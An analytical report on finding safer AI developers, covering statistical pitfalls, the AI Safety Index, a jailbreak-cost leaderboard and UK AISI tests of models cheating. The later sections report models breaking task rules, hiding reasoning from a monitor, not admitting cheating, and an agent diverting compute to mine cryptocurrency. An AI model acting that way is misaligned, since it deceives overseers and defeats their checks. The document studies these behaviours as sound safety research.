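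Henderson, Raynor and colleagues acknowledge that failing the test does not prove a company was lucky. Collins chose his companies for their share returns, while the test used return on assets. The simulation's baseline also includes the usual tendency of companies to stay in the top tenth from year to year. Good management may be one reason for that tendency, so a company could be well managed without standing out from the simulation. Workplace Insight's *What we have wrong about why some companies are more successful than others* (2019) reports separate research by Phebo Wibbens suggesting that a company's advantage can last more than three times as long as strategy experts had believed.

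Raynor and Ahmed (2013) chose winners more carefully, using a statistical screen, and found that customer focus, innovation and risk-taking were about as common at average companies as at exceptional ones. They ended with only two broad rules, to compete on something other than price and to put raising revenue ahead of cutting costs, and advised companies to change anything else as needed.

In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that the top performers may on average be less skilled than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck (2023)* explains one way this can happen. In some fields, early success makes later success easier, as when a song climbs the charts because people hear that it is popular. If luck can carry moderately skilled performers to the top, they may outnumber the exceptionally skilled ones there, because moderate skill is more common. Among 8,297 acts in the American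 singles charts, those with a top-20 hit reached only about number 40 to 45 on average with their next single, while acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had better prospects.

The pattern is not universal. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a Swedish study in which men's scores on a cognitive ability test rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly at the very top. But Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes an abstract reporting that in Finland and Norway, ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. Whether the best performers are also the most skilled depends on how much luck affects the result and whether some performers are more exposed to it than others.

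### Hospitals with no deaths

A hospital's perfect record can depend heavily on luck. *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery* (Dimick and Welch, 2008) used national Medicare data to find hospitals where no patient had died after a particular high-risk operation from 1997 to 1999, then compared their death rates in 2000 with those of all other hospitals.

| Operation | Deaths in 2000, hospitals with no earlier deaths | Deaths in 2000, other hospitals |
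|---|---|---|
| Repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Removal of part of a lung for cancer | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Removal of part of the colon for cancer | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Coronary artery bypass | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Removal of part of the pancreas for cancer | 11.2% | 8.7% |

The difference was statistically significant only for pancreatic surgery, where the hospitals with no deaths on record did worse. The study cannot rule out that they had some real advantage in bypass surgery, where the plausible range ran from 39 per cent lower mortality to 4 per cent higher. But a record of no deaths did not reliably identify a safer hospital for any of the five operations.

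MDedge reports that the hospitals with no deaths had performed fewer operations, which could explain the result for pancreatic surgery. Suppose that ten large hospitals each perform 100 operations with a 5 per cent risk of death, and ten small ones each perform five with a 10 per cent risk. A large hospital has a 0.6 per cent chance of recording no deaths, and a small one has a 59 per cent chance. About six of the small hospitals will record no deaths, and probably none of the large ones will, although their risk is half as high. As in Denrell and Liu's models, the most extreme results come from the performers whose results depend most on chance. A developer with few users, or an evaluator that has tested only a few models, could have a clean record for the same reason.

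Most hospitals perform too few operations for their death rates to reveal much. In earlier work, Dimick and colleagues calculated the minimum number needed to judge a hospital's quality. For coronary artery bypass it was 219, which 90 per cent of hospitals reached. For hip replacement, where deaths are much rarer, it was 2,668, and fewer than 1 per cent of hospitals did that many.

If something has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This estimate is called the rule of three. It works because the chance of no events in n trials, at a true rate of p, is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is close to 3/n. A hospital with no deaths in 40 operations could therefore have a true death rate of up to about 7.5 per cent. It would need about 52 aneurysm repairs without a death to show that it was safer than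 the 5.8 per cent average.

The same reasoning applies to years when incidents can happen at any time. Suppose that nine AI organizations are equally safe and that each averages one serious incident a year. Each has about a 37 per cent chance of a clean year, so on average about 3.3 of the nine will have no incidents in a given year. A researcher who picked these as positive deviants would be picking them by luck alone. One clean year is compatible with an average of up to three incidents a year, so an organization would need three clean years to show that it was no worse than the others, and even then only if the researcher had chosen it beforehand. If the researcher picks the organization with the cleanest record afterwards, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one of the nine will have three clean years by luck.

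### Nine organizations and 37 practices

Suppose a researcher has nonetheless found three organizations that really are safer than the other six, and records which of 37 practices each of the nine has. Nine organizations and 37 practices match the size of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Suppose also that none of the practices affects safety and that each organization has a 50% chance of having each practice.

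If the researcher visits only the three winners, the chance that all of them have a particular practice is 1 in 8, so they will share about 4.6 of the 37 practices (37/8) by chance. Adding the six comparators removes most of these false leads. The chance that all three winners have a practice and all six comparators lack it is 1 in 512, so the researcher would expect to find only 0.07 such practices. If the researcher allows one exception among the six, the expected number rises to 0.5.

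Comparators thus protect well against false leads, but nine organizations are too few to confirm a true one. If exactly three of the nine have a practice, they could be any of 84 groups of three, only one of which consists of the three winners. A practice with no effect would therefore match the winners perfectly about 1.2 per cent of the time, a one-sided p-value of 1/84, or 0.012. If only one practice were tested, that would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But testing 37 practices gives 37 chances of a false match, and the standard correction divides the threshold by 37, giving 0.00135. Even a practice wholly responsible for the winners' safety could not pass that threshold.

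With three winners, the study would need at least 18 organizations, which give 816 possible groups of three, for a perfect match to have a p-value below the threshold. If half of the organizations counted as winners, 12 would be enough, but the top half of an industry are hardly outliers.

The correction is stricter than necessary if organizations tend to adopt certain practices together. An organization that publishes its test results may also publish its safety framework and admit outside evaluators, so 37 practices might amount to only ten or so separate tests. But then the study could not tell which of the practices adopted together mattered. It would be better to test fewer practices. A researcher who names four in advance can use a threshold of 0.0125, which a perfect match would just pass. One exception among the comparators raises the p-value to 4/84, or 0.048, which passes only if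 the study tests a single practice.

### Better designs and what they leave unsolved

Including ordinary organizations shows which habits successful organizations share with everyone else, and including failed ones removes survivorship bias. Failed AI organizations may be hard to study after their staff have left and their documents have disappeared, so it would be easier to list every organization at the start and follow them all, including any that close, merge or stop training advanced models. Recording their practices before anyone knows the results would also prevent the halo effect from biasing the descriptions. It would not rule out reverse causation, because earlier success may have shaped both the practices and the later results. The sample would also stay small.

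Repeated measurement helps separate lasting differences from luck. Of the nine equally safe organizations in the example, on average about 3.3 would have a clean first year, but only 1.2 would have two clean years in a row and 0.45 would have three. The results would still reflect any lasting differences in users, funding or exposure to risk, so comparisons would still need to be like for like. AI organizations also change quickly. By the time a developer has a five-year record, it may have different managers and very different models, and its early results may reveal little about its current practices.

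Researchers can also shrink their estimates by moving each organization's observed result towards the group average, and moving it further when the result rests on less evidence. Suppose the organizations' true rates average one incident a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a single year, luck accounts for about four fifths of the variation in the observed results, so the best estimate keeps only one fifth of each organization's distance from the average. An organization with no incidents gets an estimate of 0.8 a year instead of zero, and one with four incidents gets 1.6. After five years without incidents, the estimate falls to 0.44.

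*Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance* (Denrell, Fang and Zhao, 2013) applies related reasoning to companies and allows for the fact that early success can lead to more success. Shrinkage makes a researcher less likely to mistake a lucky organization for an excellent one. But the researcher has to know how much organizations really differ, which is hard to estimate from nine of them. Shrinkage also pulls a true outlier towards the average. If small organizations are generally less safe, as small hospitals may be at pancreatic surgery, the researcher should pull their results towards the average for small organizations, because the overall average would make them look safer than they are. Even a perfect ranking would not show why some organizations do better.

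To find out why, researchers can trace the steps from cause to outcome within each case. If a developer credits an outside evaluator for its safety record, researchers can check whether the evaluator found dangerous flaws, whether the developer learned of them before release, and whether it then fixed them. Dated records of each step are less open to the halo effect than a manager's memory. They can also reveal reverse causation, for example if the evaluator arrived only after the safety record had improved. Each organization also yields many such observations, which helps when there are only nine organizations to study.

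An explanation also has to account for roughly the whole difference between organizations. Henderson, Raynor and colleagues calculated that the drug company Merck earned about $17 billion more over 41 years than it would have with its rival Eli Lilly's return on assets, so an explanation of Merck's advantage has to account for about that much. Similarly, if an evaluator's findings prevented two incidents and the developer had 20 fewer than comparable organizations, the evaluator accounts for only a tenth of the difference. Prevented incidents are difficult to count, however, because someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise. A practice that has been shown to work in one organization may also fail in another that has less money, fewer skilled staff or managers who ignore the findings.

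## The AI Safety Index: grading developers on their practices

AI developers have no equivalent of hospital death rates, so anyone looking for outliers among them is likely to start with the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, covers nine companies. Because the index mostly grades practices, it is more useful for listing them than for finding positive deviants.

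### How the panel graded nine companies

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey they sent to each company. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains and passed it to seven outside experts on AI and its governance. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well, giving each company one grade per domain and deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds about a third of a point, and a minus subtracts the same amount.

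| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
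| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

The last three companies failed overall. The numerical scores are more informative than the overall letter grades, which seem to be rounded down. Anthropic's C+ is 0.04 points short of a B-, and xAI's F is 0.05 points short of a D-. The institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

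Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, roughly the difference between a C+ and a B-. The widest gap between consecutive ranks, 0.69 points, separates Google DeepMind from Meta. The scores therefore point to a leading group of three more clearly than to a single outlier.

The panel held every company to the same absolute standards "regardless of company size or geography". That suits a public scorecard, since a small company's model can still do harm. But the index is not a like-for-like comparison, because a company with more staff can write more policies and run more tests.

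### Practices that separate high and low scorers

Three practices from the institute's evidence illustrate how the companies differ. The entries on outside testing refer to one recent model from each company.

| | Outside testers before release | Whistleblowing policy | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Published | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive |
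| OpenAI | Five organizations, two of them government bodies | Published | Company leadership, advised by a safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Three firms | Some details or related policies available | No single role named |
| Meta | Eight firms | Some details or related policies available | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI | Not specified | None published | Not defined |
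| Z.ai | None | None published | No safety framework |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | None mentioned publicly | None published | No safety framework |

These practices distinguish the top four companies from the other five much better than they distinguish the four from each other. Anthropic named the fewest outside testers of the four, and one reviewer criticized its "minimal external footprint". Meta named the most, but they include Scale AI, which Meta backs. Meta's outside tests finished before its staff began using the model widely, while OpenAI's finished afterwards. The institute writes that only OpenAI disclosed this timing, although the institute's own evidence table includes Meta's answer. A dangerous model can do damage inside a company before its release, so Meta may have the better practice on timing, despite its D+ for risk assessment.

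Some potentially important practices do not distinguish the companies. None of the nine reported having independent experts check its tests for dangerous capabilities. None ran a controlled trial to learn whether the assessed model makes people better at causing harm, although Anthropic had run one on its previous model.

A whistleblowing policy should allow staff to report a danger without losing their jobs. The published policies offer several reporting channels, some anonymous, and cover breaches of the company's safety framework. But even the best companies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works. Reviewers also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies, a mismatch that a study would miss if it recorded only whether a policy existed. Meta, for example, had a reasonable written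 policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing the company.

In practice, authority to halt a release also differs from what an organization chart suggests. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice, a power that reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety framework, approves decisions to develop or release models, but the chief executive has the final say. The board and a trust that helps choose its directors must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with competitors. Neither company clearly gives junior employees a right to halt a release comparable to a sailor's right to abort a landing on an aircraft carrier.

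### Weakened pledges to pause

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Anthropic had replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other companies' models, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the others' and avoid raising the overall risk. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its pledge and that Meta had also retreated from its own.

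If every company waits for its competitors to stop, none will, although each can argue that stopping alone would achieve little. One reviewer concluded that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, because reviewers found its definitions, thresholds and threat analysis the most detailed.

A count like METR's, of frameworks that set conditions for halting development, can treat a firm promise and a conditional one as the same practice. A researcher would therefore need to record the wording and date of each promise, then find out whether the company kept it when doing so was expensive.

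### Grading practices versus measuring outcomes

Suppose a researcher picks Anthropic as a positive deviant because it has the highest score, then looks for what it does differently. Anthropic publishes a whistleblowing policy, a detailed safety framework and the standing instructions it gives its models. But the reviewers gave Anthropic high grades partly because it does these things. The researcher would have rediscovered the index's criteria without learning whether meeting any of them reduces harm. Bradley and colleagues avoided this circularity by ranking hospitals on treatment times and asking about their practices separately.

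A few indicators are even less directly tied to outcomes. Companies receive credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement, one of the institute's own projects, that opposes building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until it is safe. The institute acknowledges that companies' promises are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" and that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, which often distinguished the best hospitals.

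The Current Harms domain comes closest to measuring outcomes, but three of its nine indicators concern practices: protecting safeguards from later changes to the model, marking AI-generated content and respecting users' privacy. A fourth covers military work and the rules companies set for it. Four more are collections of standard tests, which measure how a model behaves but not what happens when people use it. High test scores don't always reflect strong safety practices. Alibaba Cloud had no safety framework, but its model scored 0.98 out of 1 on one Stanford test collection, while Anthropic's scored 0.96. Meta's model had no results on any of the four collections, so the company's D- had to be based on other evidence.

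The remaining indicator, major safety incidents, is the closest the index comes to measuring outcomes. It includes researchers' estimate that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualized images in less than two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children. This incident helps explain xAI's F in the domain. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that Current Harms grades had already fallen considerably in the previous edition, partly because of incidents involving OpenAI's ChatGPT.

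The list of incidents is still a weak basis for ranking companies. It does not adjust for how many people use each company's models, and it mixes different kinds of events. Hackers stole Mistral's source code, which is a security failure, not something its models did. Anthropic's entry includes a contested report, which the company has neither confirmed nor denied, that the US military used its model in a strike on an Iranian school. Some incidents are public only because the company looked for and reported them. Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organizations. Alibaba researchers described in a paper how one of their AI agents had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training.

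Individual incidents can be more informative than the total because they sometimes connect a practice to an outcome. In 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT months earlier and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, and the attacker opened another account. After the attack, the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A report might not have prevented the attack, but the incident shows where the decision was made and gives researchers a specific practice to compare across companies.

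### Stability, disagreement and disclosure

A useful ranking of outliers should not change much when little has changed at the organizations. The top of the Index has been fairly steady. Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, reported a change of order in July 2025. According to American Bazaar, the next edition ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third, the same order as in Summer 2026. However, the panel was largely the same in the last two editions, and 35 of the 37 indicators carried over, so the results should be similar even if the Index does not measure safety well.

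Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The ranks make the movement look larger than it was, because every company from fourth to seventh place in the Winter 2025 edition had a D. By the summer Meta had a D+ and xAI an F, but the cause of this split is uncertain. Meta had published a fuller safety framework and a long safety report on its new model. xAI had the image scandal and, for the first time since the first edition, did not answer the survey. The institute had also changed the measure by adding the indicators on incidents and military use.

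The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot calculate how much the reviewers disagreed, but their comments show some differences. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. If one of four reviewers grading a domain raised a company's grade by a full letter, its domain score would rise by 0.25 points and its overall score by about 0.04. That would be enough to swap Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but not Anthropic and OpenAI. A reviewer who favoured one company in every domain would have a larger effect. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so a good reputation could have raised a company's grades in several domains.

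Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A strict panel would lower everyone's grades without necessarily changing the ranking. But companies score higher on one indicator if their leaders speak publicly about extreme risks, which could favour those that share the panel's outlook.

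Disclosure is more clearly connected with the scores. The five companies that answered the survey all scored higher than the four that did not, although Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, on either side of the divide, have nearly the same score. Answering gave reviewers more evidence and earned some credit in itself, and companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

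National rules complicate the comparison further. The institute notes that Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators in other ways. China also requires labels on AI-generated content, so a Chinese company's good result on that indicator may mostly reflect the law.

Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models for anyone to download and modify. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can inspect the models. Releasing models this way may explain part of Mistral's score, since one indicator favours companies that keep control of their models. It does not explain why Mistral had no safety framework or published whistleblowing policy. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release their leading models this way, and both scored higher.

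Other ratings provide limited independent confirmation. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety frameworks, updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, though the institute's own panel decided the grades. If both rank the same company first, that may be partly because they asked the same questions about the same documents. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models. It could help separate openness from other practices, but a high score would not show that a company causes less harm.

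### The dispute over Anthropic

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls the company "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the organizers' own account, reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

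The statement makes four charges:

- Anthropic warns that AI which improves itself could escape human control, but is racing to build it first.
- It uses a reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public.
- It has quietly weakened its safety pledges.
- It has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

Most of this is compatible with Anthropic's first place in the index. The reviewers compared nine companies and thought none of them good enough, while the statement is about whether one company deserves to be called safe. It acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, and singles Anthropic out because of its branding. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute that publishes the index, signed the statement. The index's reviewers also criticized the weakened pledges, and several described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards self-improving AI.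 Anthropic's lowest grade, a D+ for existential safety, reflects similar worries. But Anthropic's model had the best average of the eight models tested on the Center for AI Safety's own benchmarks, which the index includes.

The two assessments do conflict on lobbying. The index's reviewers considered Anthropic's engagement with safety regulation generally positive, while the statement calls it self-serving without giving examples. Both could be right, since a rule can protect the public and also burden a company's competitors. Resolving this would require looking at particular bills and the changes Anthropic asked lawmakers to make.

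The number of signatures adds little evidence about Anthropic's practices. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. He and the safety researchers who signed may object to Anthropic for opposite reasons. Some other signatories have founded their own AI companies.

Before the statement appeared, Anthropic had set out a position on pausing that offers a partial defence. It supports an option to slow or pause development if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that others can verify. Its safety framework also lets it consider how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. On this view, a relatively careful company may do more good by staying at the front than by leaving the field to less careful ones. But the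 index's panel wants companies to keep their promise to pause regardless of what their competitors do.

Who is right depends largely on how Anthropic affects other companies, which a score for each company's own practices doesn't measure. If competition from Anthropic makes them release models sooner, the overall danger could increase despite its better practices. But Anthropic could reduce the danger, even though its own models carry risks, if other companies copy its testing and safeguards. A researcher could look for evidence of these effects by comparing when companies adopted particular safeguards, weakened their pledges and brought releases forward.

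## Tests of AI models: resistance to misuse and rates of cheating

While the AI Safety Index mostly grades practices, several organizations test the models. Their results are the closest thing to an outcome measure for AI developers. Some tests measure how hard it is to get a model to help with something dangerous. Others measure how often a model breaks the rules without being told to while working on a task. Testers can test every model under the same conditions, and both kinds of test record behaviour that developers want to prevent, though neither counts real harm.

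### The cost of getting past a model's safeguards

Safeguards against misuse are technical measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, even to someone trying hard to get it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, screen users' messages and the models' replies, and use monitoring systems to check a model's reasoning before the user gets an answer. A technique that defeats these measures is called a jailbreak.

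In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared the safeguards of four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers ran the same attacks on each model under the same conditions, seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas, so that an attacker could reuse it. They then estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

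| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |

The highest cost is at least 240 times the lowest. It is a lower bound because nobody found a universal jailbreak for the top two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts. If none worked, the report gives the lowest cost that is statistically compatible with that failure. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The test can therefore separate good safeguards from poor ones, but it cannot show whether the top two models are equally secure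 or one is ten times as hard to break as the other.

The cost figures also don't show whether strong safeguards make a model refuse legitimate requests. A model that refused every question about biology would be hard to misuse in that field, but it would also be useless to biologists. Similarly, a mental health unit can look good because heavy sedation reduces the need for restraint. Anyone holding up the top two models as examples would first have to check how often they refuse legitimate requests.

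The results only partly match the grades in the AI Safety Index. Google DeepMind received a C+ for risk assessment, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, while xAI received a D-. In this test, however, Gemini's safeguards were closer to Grok's than to Claude's. One test of one model per company cannot establish how well the index predicts security, but it suggests that companies with similar grades for published practices can have very different results. A lack of money is unlikely to explain Gemini's result, since Google is far richer than Anthropic.

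A developer with excellent safeguards may still do little to reduce overall harm because, as FAR.AI points out, an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. If the attacker switches to a model with weaker safeguards, the careful developer's record improves but the public is no safer. Spreading good safeguards to the developers that lag furthest behind may therefore matter more than improving the strongest safeguards.

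### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. It sets out the attacks that a leading model should withstand, and includes only those that other developers' defences can already stop. A model that fails the standard can therefore be broken by attacks that a competitor can block, though a model that meets it may still be insecure.

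This reasoning is close to positive deviance, since it assumes that some members of the group have already solved the problem and that the rest could do the same. FAR.AI completed only part of the method, however:

1. It identified the best performers by testing four models in the same way, although the top two tied.
2. It partly explained their results. It credits "more than a year of steady investment in layered defenses" and links each weakness it found to a known class of attack with a known defence. It does not describe visits or interviews that could show how developers organized this work, such as who could delay a release until the defences were ready.
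3. It did not report testing, in a wider sample of developers, whether those with a particular defence get better results.
4. It began to spread the solution by publishing the standard and suggesting that governments use it when they buy AI systems.

Skipping the third stage matters less for a technical defence than for a management practice. When a filter blocks a known attack, the cause leads directly to the result, as it did when hospitals summoned the heart attack team with a single call. A developer could also run the same attacks with the filter on and then off, which is a better test than a survey. FAR.AI's broader explanation, that steady investment produced the defences, has not been tested in a comparable way.

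The standard also specifies results instead of practices, so a developer has to withstand certain attacks but can decide how. This leaves room for better methods than those now in use, but a developer that fails learns less about what to change in its organization.

### Effort as an explanation for strong safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one system and more than seven hours for the other, about 40 times as long. The report does not name the systems, and AISI did not intend to compare developers.

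Some of that difference could reflect six months of progress across the industry. But progress over time cannot explain the gap AISI found among very recent releases, where some systems fell to basic attacks while others took specialists many hours. AISI's experts had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. Those systems were older than the ones on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but the record is a reason to doubt that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have no universal jailbreaks.

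AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, although more capable models might be expected to recognize tricks better. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition, which it ran with the security company Gray Swan. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). The R² between capability and resistance was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about 10 per cent of the differences in resistance.

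That figure is imprecise. If AISI's comparison covered all 22 models, the true share of the variation explained by capability could be anything from zero to about 40 per cent. Capability may therefore explain somewhat more than AISI's result suggests, but most of the variation would still have another source.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into building, testing and deploying them. The weak link with capability does not establish this, because the remaining 90 per cent could also come from differences in training, product design or luck. AISI works with developers to find and fix weaknesses, so its staff are well placed to judge who has made an effort. But it gives no figures for spending or staff time that others could check.

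The best evidence for AISI's explanation is its finding that experts could take much longer to break the same model's safeguards against biological misuse than its safeguards against other kinds of misuse. The company, its culture and the model's general ability are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The particular effort developers have put into biological safeguards could explain it, but biological misuse may also be easier to guard against, because fewer legitimate users ask for similar things.

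"Effort" is still too broad a practice for another company to copy. AISI mentions three more specific ones:

- training a model to reason about safety rules, as OpenAI does
- adding separate monitoring systems that screen conversations as they happen, as Anthropic does
- searching for universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly

Companies introduced these measures at around the same time, so we cannot tell from the improvement in safeguards how much each one contributed. There is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes.

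### Cheating in the UK Institute's security tests

AISI has also measured how often models cheat. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, models had to hack their way to a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while staying within the limits of the task. The models were not told to cheat, and AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or did something the rules prohibited.

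Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. In ordinary use, it can also mislead people who cannot easily check the work, for instance when a model does AI safety research.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives cheating rates for five models, each tested in 475 runs. The plausible ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated as if every run were independent.

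| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11.0–17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 9.6–15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 8.5–14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 6.5–11.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 5.4–10.2% |

The cheating rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview differ by 6.3 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 10.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The rates of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by only 2.3 points. The plausible range for that difference runs from 1.6 points in GPT-5.5's favour to 6.2 in Opus 4.7's, so the data cannot show which of them cheats less.

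These ranges are probably too narrow, because models cheat more on some tasks than on others, and repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. If the 475 runs were 95 tasks attempted five times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, they would give only about as much information as 158 independent runs. The range for GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview would widen to between −0.5 and 13.1 points, and even the largest gap in the table could be due to chance. If all five models attempted the same tasks, though, AISI could compare them task by task, which would remove the effect of differences between tasks and probably narrow the range again.

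The two Anthropic models cheated less often than any of the three OpenAI models, averaging 8.4 per cent of runs against 12.7 per cent. But there are ten ways to pick two models from five, so Anthropic's two would have the lowest rates one time in ten even if the developer made no difference. More runs of the same models would not change those odds. A fair comparison of the companies needs more models from each, and learning anything about their practices also requires more companies.

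#### Detecting the cheating

AISI used an AI monitor to read what each model did and label the cheating. Staff refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against known examples, but it could still miss cases, so AISI describes the rates as lower bounds. Missed cases would not change the ranking if the monitor missed the same share for every model, but unequal shares could. For example, if it missed 30 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat and none of GPT-5.5's, the true rate for Opus 4.7 would be 13.0 per cent, higher than GPT-5.5's 11.4 per cent.

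Cheating may have been detected unevenly across models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning in 87 per cent of its cheating cases, because the model controls when it reasons in writing. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The monitor still had access to the models' actions, but it had less evidence for distinguishing forbidden actions from innocent ones that looked similar.

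When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. NIST, the US standards agency, treats its counts of cheating as records of what its detection tool found, not as absolute claims about any model.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can automatically record whether a model takes one. This is meant to avoid relying on human or AI judges, who can be unreliable. The method resembles the electronic counters that recorded handwashing in the Brazilian hospital. It makes comparisons fairer, but it directly measures only the planted kinds of cheating.

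#### Training as the explanation

AISI found that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often than less capable ones. It concluded that the rate depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, including training meant to make it behave well. This inference is reasonable, but AISI reached it mainly by ruling out capability as a sufficient explanation. It did not compare particular training techniques, and five models from two developers would be too few to separate the effects of different techniques.

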